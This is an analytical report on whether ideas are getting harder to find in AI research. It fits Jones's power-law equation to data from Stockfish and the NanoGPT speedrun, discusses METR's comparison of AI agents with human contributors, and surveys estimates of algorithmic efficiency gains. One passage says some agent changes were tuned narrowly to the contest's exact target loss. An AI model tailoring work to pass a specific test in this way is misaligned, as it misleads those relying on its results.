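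For chips, research productivity depends heavily on whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Doubling every two years for 43 years raises density about three million-fold. With 18 times as many researchers, each one adds over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip in a year as a researcher in the early 1970s did, but contributes only one-eighteenth as much to the percentage growth rate. The power-law model needs the percentage measure because its threshold concerns relative growth. A decline in that measure does not show that researchers achieve less in absolute terms.

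Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, dispute the conclusion itself. Using detailed Census Bureau data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, they find that the percentage gain in productivity from 1% more research spending has risen sharply, and so has the return on an additional dollar. This seriously challenges the idea that one constant r describes manufacturing. It less clearly contradicts a positive β, because a firm may gain more from its own research than it used to while the economy as a whole still needs more research to sustain a given growth rate.

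Measuring effort is also difficult. Erdil and colleagues point out that the count of researchers depends on how broadly the field is defined, and that a narrow count often grows much faster in a new field because it starts from a lower base. Suppose A grows one log point a year. If the number of specialists also grows one log point a year, r is 1. If the wider field also contributes and grows half as fast, r is 2. Bloom and colleagues left out many cases because they could not match the research to the improvement. For example, they wanted to include the falling price of light, but it depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to count it all.

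### A logarithm in place of a power

In a rival to Jones's equation, the number of ideas grows with the logarithm of cumulative research effort, so each doubling of that effort yields the same number of new ideas. Whether the two conflict depends on how much each idea raises A. If every idea raises A by the same percentage, the number of ideas is proportional to ln A, and each doubling of cumulative effort raises A by the same factor. The same result follows from Jones's equation with a constant r when effort grows exponentially.

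The two forms do conflict if each idea adds the same absolute amount to A. In that case A itself rises with the logarithm of cumulative effort, S:

A = c·ln S

where c is a constant. The rate of improvement is c·R/S, or equivalently c·R·e^(−A/c). Difficulty now rises exponentially with A, faster than any power of it. With research effort fixed, the local exponent is −A/c, which keeps falling as A grows. If AI supplies effort in proportion to A, the exponent rises by 1, to 1 − A/c, which is still below 1 at every positive level of A. Under this form, research effort proportional to A can never produce an explosion, however large c is.

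Some arguments work equally well with either form. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. According to the paper, total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. In Jones's equation, once growth has settled down, multiplying the growth rate of effort by ten also multiplies the growth rate of A by ten. In the logarithmic form, it multiplies the number of ideas produced each year by ten. If effort grew at 5% a year over the last century, fitting a comparable century into a decade would therefore require growth of about 63% a year under either form. The choice of form does affect whether AI research could sustain such growth by itself.

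In principle, we can use data to choose between the forms, because exponentially growing effort makes A grow exponentially under Jones's equation and linearly under the logarithmic form. If A rises from 1 to 3 in the first year, it would reach 9 and then 27 over the next two years under Jones's equation, but only 5 and then 7 under the logarithmic form. If we plot ln A against the logarithm of cumulative effort, the points approach a straight line with slope r under Jones's equation, whereas the line flattens under the logarithmic form because each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to an ever larger A.

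How much data this takes depends on r. In the table, λ is 1, and both forms start at A = 1 with the same returns to a small increase in effort.

| Cumulative effort, relative to the start | Jones, r = 1 | Logarithmic, same initial returns | Jones, r = 0.32 | Logarithmic, same initial returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| 16 | 16 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
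| 1,024 | 1,024 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 3.2 |

The forms are easier to distinguish when progress is rapid. If r is near 1, as some estimates for software suggest, they differ by two thirds after a fourfold rise in cumulative effort. If r is as low as Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy, the same rise produces a difference of less than 10%, which ordinary measurement error could hide.

Changing the unit of measurement can turn one form into the other. If A is proportional to ln S, then e^A is a power of S, so when a quantity follows the logarithmic form, its exponential follows Jones's. Elo ratings and the odds of winning at chess are related in this way. Erdil and colleagues recommend using Jones's equation for whichever quantity we expect to grow exponentially when research effort does, and they warn that it may not be obvious whether that is some measure X, its logarithm or its exponential.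 There is less choice for algorithmic efficiency, because the number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can run depends on the amount of computation each one uses, not on its logarithm.

A single average growth rate can't show which form of the equation is correct, because any form with an adjustable constant can match it. Epoch AI reports that for most kinds of software, the best data are only an average rate of improvement over several years. Erdil and colleagues calculate that even if Jones's equation is correct, estimating δ, λ and β requires values of A at four or more dates, along with the effort between them, and random variation in progress raises that number. Testing the equation against a rival requires an even longer record, preferably one in which the growth rate of effort changed.

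## Estimating the exponent where every improvement is logged: chess engines and training speed records

AI companies do not publish the data needed to fit Jones's equation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the biggest unknowns include how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside these companies and how the companies divide research spending between people and computation. Two public projects come closer to providing complete data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much each new version improves and count the tests that went into it. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, publishes the code for every new record.

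### The ratio and the full fit

Estimating r as the ratio of growth rates, g_A/g_R, requires only two numbers, but it assumes that efficiency is already growing at the steady rate that effort can sustain. If it isn't, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if a team of constant size improves its software, g_R is zero and the estimate is infinite, whatever the true values of λ and β. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio also works if effort keeps rising and λ is large, because recent effort then outweighs all earlier effort. The ratio can mislead when λ is small.

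The alternative is to fit the whole equation to a series of measurements. Taking logarithms of the relative growth rate gives

ln g_A = ln δ + λ·ln R − β·ln A

A regression can then estimate λ from how growth varies with effort, and β from how growth varies with the level of A already reached. This requires A to rise in every period, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, which violates that requirement. Erdil and colleagues therefore prefer to start from the integrated equation for A^β. They add random variation to it and look for the parameter values that make the observed history most probable.

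Even a long record may not separate λ from β if effort and efficiency rise smoothly together. If the correlation between their logarithms is ρ, n observations estimate each parameter only about as precisely as n(1 − ρ²) observations would if the logarithms were uncorrelated. In Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy, ρ is about 0.974, so 67 annual values are equivalent to about three.

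Erdil and colleagues' fit to these data gave a β of 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and a λ of 1.3 (standard error 0.8). Their estimate of r, 0.25 (standard error 0.06), was much more stable, but only when they left out the cases where λ came out negative. They also could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. The low r for the whole economy therefore depends on assuming that research effort had an effect.

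Effort may also respond to progress. If a promising new idea speeds up a project and attracts more researchers, effort and growth rise together even if the newcomers contribute little, so the estimate of λ comes out too high. If a team works harder whenever progress slows, the estimate comes out too low. Either error carries over to the estimate of r. Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that changes effort but doesn't affect progress in any other way, as an unexpected donation of computers might. Erdil and colleagues could not find a convincing instrument with enough data.

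### Stockfish

Stockfish's developers measure improvements in Elo points. Erdil and colleagues convert these into efficiency using the project's figures on how many Elo points the program gains from extra computing time. A gain of E points multiplies efficiency by e^(E/143), so a gain of about 99 points doubles it. For example, a version 50 points stronger than the last one is 42% more efficient, so it needs about 30% less computing time to play as well as the last one.

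They measure research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a distributed platform that checks whether proposed changes make the program stronger. This count has an important advantage over a list of successful changes because it includes the failures, but it gives a routine adjustment the same weight as an idea that took months of thought. The data contain 255 efficiency values and daily effort values.

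In 2020 efficiency jumped when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. A model with only small, regular fluctuations would fit this jump poorly, so Erdil and colleagues allowed for occasional large upward jumps. They used the bootstrap to estimate standard errors, repeating the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data.

| Parameter | Estimate | Bootstrap standard error |
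|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The fixed-effort exponent, 1 − β, is therefore 0.52, more than seven standard errors below 1. If the number of tests stays constant, each doubling of efficiency reduces the relative growth rate by 28%. Doubling the number of tests raises it by only 31%. The estimate of r is also below 1, but by little more than one standard error, so the data are also compatible with values above 1. The Stockfish data are thus fairly clear evidence of diminishing returns at fixed effort, but they don't show whether research effort that rose in proportion to efficiency would offset them.

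The separate estimates are possible because testing and efficiency did not rise in step, as research and productivity did in the American data. Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests matters at all, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected a λ of zero (p = 0.004). When they fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, the likelihood it gave the rest was about 16 times that given by a model that ignored effort. That is a modest advantage, and they warn that other controls or a different specification could overturn the result. Volunteers may also have tested more when the project looked promising.

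The ratio method divides efficiency growth of 55% a year by growth in the number of tests of 23% a year, which gives an r of 2.4. This is far above 1 and almost three times the fitted r. With the fitted values, effort growing by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish's faster growth would fade in the model, but the ratio method assumes it is permanent.

### Solvers and reinforcement learning

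Erdil and colleagues applied a Bayesian method to three cases outside language and vision: SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true; programs for linear programming; and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. For each case, they started with wide distributions for λ and β and updated them on the only growth figure they had, an average rate of progress. They measured effort by counting the people who published papers on each subject.

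| Software | Efficiency doubles every | β, median and 90% interval | r, median and 90% interval | r by the ratio method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 0.65 (0.14 to 2.89) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.29 (0.25 to 4.95) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.02 (0.21 to 3.91) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.66 |

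All three medians are above 1, as is the value of 1.44 for computer vision, but this is much weaker evidence than the Stockfish result. With only one observation, the medians stay fairly close to the simple ratios, and in chess the ratio was almost three times too high. Correcting an error of that size here would bring the values for linear programming and reinforcement learning well below 1.

SAT solvers are the only case in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1, but their doubling time is only roughly inferred from the finding that better algorithms helped at least as much as better hardware and the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

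We also can't use these cases to test whether the fixed-effort exponent is below 1, because the starting distributions allowed only positive values of β, which ruled out an exponent of 1 or more. Reinforcement learning has a further problem. Its efficiency is measured by the number of trials a system needs to learn, but Epoch AI notes that its model of automated research requires a different quantity, how much research a given amount of computation can run. Epoch AI puts more weight on Stockfish, which has the best data.

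### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is closer to AI research. Contestants train a language model, starting from a design with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on text it has not seen. At that loss, the model gives the right token a typical probability of about one in 27. The target matches a reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to a copy of the contest's rules at Ecosyste.ms. Contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips but may change almost everything else about the training method. Because the contest measures time, they can improve their results by using the chips more efficiently as well as by reducing the number of operations.

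In April, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records by origin and by the depth of the idea behind each. The deepest early contribution was Muon, a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each error). According to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), Muon reduced training time by 21%.

Recent records have improved on earlier ones by much smaller amounts. djdumpling and two classmates at Yale ran dozens of failed experiments before saving 0.6 seconds with a change to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). The fastest time reported by June came from an automated AI research system, according to a social-media post by Wang (2026).

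| Date | Training time | Change behind the record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a 21% reduction |
| November 2024 | 7.2 minutes | Extra connections between layers, 8% |
| November 2024 | About 5 minutes | A newly released attention library, 30% |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | Start of METR's later period |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds | Record 78 |
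| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | New attention gate, 0.7% |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | Automated AI research system, 3.0% |

Progress slowed sharply after the first eight months. Training speed rose about fourteenfold by January 2025, but only another 2.3-fold over the following fifteen months. The average record cut training time by roughly 14% in the first period and 1.3% in the second.

Within the second period, however, the average percentage gain per record did not shrink. The period had several fast stretches, which came from many small changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes from 2025 that each saved between half a second and four seconds.

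The early gains were large partly because they drew on research already done outside the contest. METR calculates that techniques imported directly from papers and libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work a further 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Inventions accounted for only one of the first 20 records but a third of the later ones.

### Whether improvements are costing more

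To estimate β, we also need the effort behind each record. In July, METR (2026) published estimates from two sources. Two leading contributors reported spending 142 hours on six records that together improved speed by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used a language model, Opus 4.6, to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. After METR raised these estimates to match the contributors' reports, they came to about 16 hours per 1% since January 2025. At $150 an hour, METR rounds this to $2,500.

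For the period before January 2025, when most ideas were imported, the same method gives only about $200 per 1%. If we accept both figures and set λ to 1, β is roughly 1.4 and the fixed-effort exponent roughly −0.4. But the early figure leaves out the research that produced the imported techniques. Including it would make the early gains more expensive and lower β, though nobody knows by how much.

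In the later period, METR found that the cost of each 1% stayed about the same while training speed doubled. In Jones's equation with λ set to 1, that cost is multiplied by 2^β each time speed doubles, so a constant cost implies β is about 0. The fixed-effort exponent would then be about 1, and a research team of constant size could sustain exponential progress. This is the strongest evidence here against diminishing returns, but it covers only one doubling. With the β estimated for Stockfish, the cost would have risen by 39% over that doubling.

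METR's data may not be good enough to detect such a rise. For one record, the language model estimated about 7 hours, but the contributor reported 40. The model worked mainly from the successful code, whereas the contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If ideas are getting harder to find, most of the extra hours would go into those failed ideas.

The estimates also leave out general thinking between records. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours on such thinking over a year, compared with METR's total of 1,650 hours for the entire contest. METR calls the evidence for constant effort very weak and doubts that β would stay near 0 over a wider range.

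Even if the hours per 1% were constant, difficulty could have increased. Both contributors said that their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas had become harder to find, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. An hour of their work therefore represented more research effort than before, so counting hours alone underestimates β.

### What extra spending buys

METR collected these figures to compare people with AI agents, systems that can write code and run experiments by themselves. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and human researchers make equal progress. Below that budget the agent makes more progress, and above it people do. Calculating the horizon requires one curve of progress against spending for agents and another for people. METR assumes the curve for people is a straight line of 1% per $2,500.

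METR started six AI models from record 78 and spent up to $10,000 on each over five days, including computation for experiments. It reran their best solutions more than 40 times each, because random variation in training can look like progress. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 showed no improvement in these reruns. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

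These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, as METR shows for the two strongest models.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The human and agent curves cross at each horizon, so the table also indicates how the agents' returns changed. GPT-5.5 had gained about 0.92% after $2,300 and about 0.94% after $9,400, so the later spending achieved little. At METR's central estimate, people would have gained nearly 3% for the extra $7,100. These figures do not depend on which human cost is right.

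The maintainer of the speedrun judged that roughly 70% of the two models' ideas were good enough to include, though these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speedup. Some ideas were useful, such as the faster data loading in GPT-5.5's version. Others depended too closely on the exact target loss of 3.28. In one, part of the network stopped learning once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

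The test has other limits. Record 78 already included improvements by AI systems, so some of the gains that suit agents may have been gone. The agents also ran many experiments, probably inefficiently, and these made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. On the other hand, developers may have trained their models on this contest. METR discarded earlier runs that started from a 2024 record because the models seemed to remember later improvements. The chosen starting point avoids this problem, as no model showed any knowledge of the records after it.

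The 3% record that Wang reported in June is about twice the gain of METR's best agent. At METR's human rate, it was worth about $7,400 of labour. The system's spending and number of failed attempts are unknown, so the record is of little use for estimating its expenditure horizon. But it shows that AI could make larger gains in this contest than METR's runs alone would suggest.

### The apple-picking model

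Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation for quick gains followed by a stall. In their apple-picking model, each possible improvement is an apple on a tree. People can reach every apple, although it takes them time to find each one. An AI system finds apples faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height. Let h be the share of apples within the AI's reach, H and M the spending on humans and machines, and u and v the rates at which each finds the remaining apples. The share still on the tree is then

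h·e^(−uH − vM) + (1 − h)·e^(−uH)

For example, suppose that the AI can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as people do for the same money. If people would pick 63% of all apples with $1 million, the AI picks 19% with its first $100,000, twice as many as people would. With about $340,000, each would pick 29%. With $1 million, the AI has picked all of the 30% it can reach.

In this example the expenditure horizon is about $340,000, but an efficient laboratory would switch to people after $135,000, when another dollar yields more apples if spent on people than on the AI. Spending a second $340,000 on the AI would add less than one percentage point, so doubling the budget of a system that matches one human researcher does not make it match two. A new model with a longer reach would bring another burst of gains and then another stall. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall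 progress to look smoother than this, since new models appear often and people use AI in their own research.

This means an r estimated from human research can be correct and still overstate what more spending on a limited AI system would achieve. Suppose we set A^β equal to ln(1/s), where s is the share of apples remaining. People working alone then follow Jones's equation with λ = 1 and a constant r of 1/β. For the AI working alone, ln(1/s) can't rise by more than ln(1/(1 − h)), so its returns fall towards zero.

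Algorithmic efficiency, A, is also no longer enough to predict progress. Two laboratories may have equally efficient methods even though one has used up all the improvements within AI's reach and the other has used none. The second can expect much more progress from the same agent. The power-law equation cannot represent this difference because A is its only measure of past progress.

Cunningham and Shetty also consider what happens if better algorithms extend the AI's reach, letting it find improvements it couldn't find before. Progress then continues without people only if there are enough undiscovered improvements just beyond its current reach. Finding them has to extend its reach further than the previous step did, or each round of improvement will be smaller than the last. Whether this leads to acceleration depends on how the undiscovered improvements are distributed, which nobody has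 measured.

The evidence supports the idea that the AI models in METR's test could find only some of the available improvements, but it does not establish that this holds in general. METR found that gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped almost at once, whereas returns for the newer models were roughly logarithmic into the thousands of dollars, so each doubling of spending bought a similar gain. If improvements divided cleanly into those an AI can find and those it can't, returns would stall more sharply than this. Improvements that get gradually harder for the AI to find would fit the newer models' results better.

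We can learn even less from the official records. METR found that the four records credited to AI systems by April 2026 contained no deep ideas, but the same was true of many recent human records. One of the four systems also found a setting that the compiled code had silently ignored, which people had missed for months, so the improvements that are easy for AI to find may differ from those that are easy for people.

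### From small records to large models

Some speedrun improvements clearly carry over to other models. Developers of much larger language models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have adopted Muon. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many recent improvements to nanochat, another project for training small language models, came from the speedrun code. Other changes save time only because the target is a loss of exactly 3.28, and the maintainer considered much of the agents' tuning less useful for other models. METR shares Ho and colleagues' concern about scale, since what helps a model of this size may do little for one with over 100 billion parameters.

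Experiments are also unusually cheap. A full training run takes less than two minutes, and the two contributors whom METR interviewed each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computation across all their records. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR notes that testing a new training method for large models may cost millions of dollars in computation. The speedrun therefore provides some evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find, but very little about how progress responds when experiments are scarce.

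The speedrun's fixed target probably makes ideas run out faster than they do in AI research as a whole, because contestants have to keep reducing the training time for one small model on one set of chips. A laboratory that runs short of improvements to small-model training can switch to larger models, another kind of data or a later stage of training, where easy gains may still be available. It can then keep improving faster than it could on the original task, so a β estimated from the speedrun's whole history is likely to be too high for the wider field.

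## How efficiency gains in machine learning are measured, and how fast they are

AI research as a whole has no public log like those of Stockfish and the speedrun. Researchers have to estimate its algorithmic efficiency from whatever developers disclosed about the size, training data and performance of finished models. Their central estimates of the yearly gain range from less than twofold to about twentyfold, partly because the studies measure different things and the data are poor.

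### Two rates for the same task

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early measurement using AlexNet, the neural network that in 2012 was best at sorting the photographs of the ImageNet dataset into categories. They re-implemented popular open-source classifiers and compared how much computation each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Ho and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that the computation needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019. It therefore halved about every 15 to 16 months, a rate of 0.54 log points a year.

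This method requires no theory of how computation turns into accuracy, because researchers only have to train the models and see when each one reaches the target. Hernandez and Brown also proposed that efficiency doubling only every five years, or growing by 0.14 log points a year, would be a sign that progress had slowed.

Two years later, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the computation needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The study fitted a scaling law to results at many levels of accuracy instead of retraining models to reach one level.

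The choice of target may explain part of the gap. Hernandez and Brown held accuracy at its 2012 level, but designers of later networks were trying to beat the best accuracy at the time. The designers' methods may therefore have saved less computation at the 2012 level than at higher levels, and a fit across all levels includes those larger savings. One central rate is about 1.7 times the other, but the fit depends on an assumed formula and its interval easily includes 16 months, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

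Rates also vary between tasks. On an English-to-French translation benchmark, Hernandez and Brown found that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, needed 61 times less computation in 2017 than an earlier design from 2014. This is a gain of 1.37 log points a year, more than double their ImageNet rate.

Even for a single task, a slightly different target can change the measured rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the computation later language models needed to match a reference model halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. Yet the losses that counted as matching Megatron-LM (2.87 to 3.06) overlapped with those for GPT-2 (2.79 to 2.93), so one target was hardly more difficult than the other. The difference in halving times more likely comes from the small number of later models with known computation in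 each range. Over a longer period, from 2019 to 2026, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold, halving about every nine months.

### From a fitted coefficient to a halving time

Ho and colleagues put little weight on these direct comparisons. Their main estimate, the 8.4 months used in the earlier examples, comes from fitting one formula to all their data. They collected over 400 language models with test results on three standard bodies of text, two of them from Wikipedia. For 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they knew the test loss, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. They used no more than three models from any one paper so that a few papers with many models would not dominate the result.

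They started from the scaling law given earlier, L = E + a/N^x + b/D^y. They dropped the floor E, which their data could not determine, and let the other two terms shrink over time:

L = (a/N^x)·e^(−mt) + (b/D^y)·e^(−nt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The coefficients m and n describe how fast better methods reduce each term for a fixed model size and dataset size.

To turn these coefficients into a halving time, we ask how much extra scale would have had the same effect. In one year, better methods multiply the first term by e^(−m). A developer with the old methods could achieve the same reduction by multiplying N by e^(m/x), so a year of progress is worth m/x log points of extra parameters. By the same reasoning, it is also worth n/y log points of extra data. Training computation is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up:

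growth rate of A = m/x + n/y

Ho and colleagues estimate m = 0.004, x = 0.068, n = 0.036 and y = 0.040. So m/x is 0.06 and n/y is 0.90, and A grows by their sum, 0.96 log points a year. At that rate A doubles every ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median of 100 fits to resampled data. The 95% interval from those fits is 4.5 to 14.3 months.

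Neither m nor n differs significantly from zero on its own. Resampled datasets that give a high value for one tend to give a low value for the other, so only the combined rate is reasonably stable.

Small errors in x and y also matter a lot, because both are small numbers in a denominator. The 95% interval for y runs from 0.023 to 0.062, so if n stays at 0.036, the data term could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.57 log points a year. Most later estimates are calculated similarly, by dividing the yearly improvement at fixed computation by the improvement from one extra log point of computation. If extra computation brings only small improvements, any given improvement in methods is equivalent to a lot of computation, and the estimated rate is high.

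Ho and colleagues chose their formula by cross-validation. They fitted each candidate to all the models except one, predicted the loss of the missing model, and repeated this for every model. They compared about 90 combinations of formula and fitting procedure. The one they chose had an average squared error of 0.0486, while formulas that left out algorithmic progress had errors of at least 0.063.

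The data are therefore clear evidence of some algorithmic progress, but much weaker evidence about the form it took. A variant in which x and y also change over time predicted just as well as the chosen formula. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best variants, the halving time was 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The estimate also depends on whether repeated passes over the same text count as additional training data. If they do, the halving time is 3.5 months among models with a known number of passes, and 9.1 months if we include the other models and assume each made a single pass.

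A more serious problem is that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at a given date. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, calls this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If the best-funded developers also have the best methods, part of what their methods achieve looks like an effect of computation, so the estimates of x and y are too high and the estimated growth of A is too low. Other patterns could make that growth estimate too high. Ho cites an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

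The interval has also widened since publication. The original halving times correspond to gains of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, but with updated data Epoch AI now gives 1.5-fold to 64-fold, around the same central estimate of about threefold.

### Benchmarks, task lengths and prices

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what a model can do. Benchmarks cover more abilities, but models often reach the maximum score on a new one within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore links 38 benchmarks through models tested on several of them. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale, and a model is predicted to get 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The paper fits these scores to 1,324 results from 179 models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach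 with different units.

They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, F:

capability = s·ln F + q

where s is the return to computation and q is the quality of a model's methods. To estimate s, they used families of models that a single developer had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of computation. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier study, in which newer models tended to have both better methods and larger budgets. Within a family, only the scale changes.

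On average, s was 0.168, and q rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77 log points a year, or about sixfold. But only three families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series and each with just four models.

| Family used to estimate s | s | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
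| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The estimate therefore depends mostly on which family one trusts. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Epoch AI also lists two alternative analyses from the same study. An ordinary regression gives a twentyfold gain a year, and a direct comparison of models gives a tenfold gain, with individual results ranging from twofold to 400-fold.

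Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. METR's time horizon is the time that a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If horizons depend on effective compute, then

growth rate of A = (growth rate of the horizon ÷ e) − growth rate of training computation

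where e is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training computation. For illustration, suppose that the horizon doubles every seven months, which was the trend from 2019 to 2025 and equals 1.19 log points a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.454, so effective compute has to grow by 2.62 log points a year. If training computation grows by 1.35 log points, or nearly fourfold, then 1.27 log points remain for algorithms.

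Their published estimate is almost the same, at 1.265 log points, or about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% interval is 0.667 to 3.614 log points, or 1.9-fold to 37-fold. As before, the estimated gain depends heavily on the return to computation. With an elasticity of 0.35 in the example above, the gain would be almost eightfold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues took the elasticity from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and they warn that it may not apply to other models. In their main model, they assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Their estimate of past progress does not need that assumption, only the link between effective compute and the horizon.

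Prices are another source of evidence. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gathered past and current prices for running language models on benchmarks. The price of a given level of performance fell between fivefold and tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between companies caused some of this fall. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open models, which many companies can offer. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining gain, about threefold a year, to algorithms. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Tadepalli cites their figure as 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

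This is a gain in the efficiency of running models, not of training them, and the two can change independently. For example, a developer may spend more on training a small model so that each answer costs less. The price of running the best models can also rise while the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer.

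Several of these figures are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months, Gundlach and colleagues' threefold annual gain, and a figure of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. As halving times, these are 8, 7.5 and 6 months. But the first is about training loss, the second is about the cost of running a model, and the third is an informal guess, so their agreement confirms less than it appears to.

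### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the highest estimates come from studying how quickly developers catch up with a capability level that others have already reached. Aaron Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared the training computation of successive models with similar capability. According to Epoch AI, the median of Scher's estimates is a 16-fold efficiency gain a year. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

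Such comparisons can be badly wrong when they use only a few models. One of Scher's trend lines implies a gain of 30,000-fold a year. In another case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. If this happened every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Such a gain can appear simply because one company is more efficient than the other, even if neither has improved its methods.

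Matching a model's capabilities can also be easier than reaching them first, because a follower can use distillation, which means training a new model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation can greatly reduce the computation needed to match the stronger model, but it does not by itself allow developers to surpass that model with the same computation. The usual figures leave out the computation that went into the stronger model, so they overstate the reduction. Catch-up rates help predict how soon other developers will have the resources to match today's best capabilities, but the power-law model requires an estimate of how much further the leading developers could get with a fixed amount of computation.

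Ho, Denain and colleagues left out distilled models for this reason, but their results still depend on which models they count. The sixfold figure is for the most capable models of their time. If they instead count the models with the best methods at each date, regardless of capability, the central estimate rises to ninefold, with results between threefold and fortyfold.

Estimates also differ in how much of the training process they cover. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers only pre-training. Developers also improve post-training, the later stage in which they teach a model to follow instructions or to reason step by step. Anson Ho's best guess for the whole process is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. The table puts the main estimates on the same scale. Intervals are 95% unless marked.

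| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training image classifiers to AlexNet's level | 1.7-fold | none | 0.54 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training image classifiers, many levels | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 | 0.92 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 0.99 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running language models, GPQA Diamond | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) | 1.17 |
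| Whitfill and colleagues | Training, measured by time horizons | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 | 1.27 |
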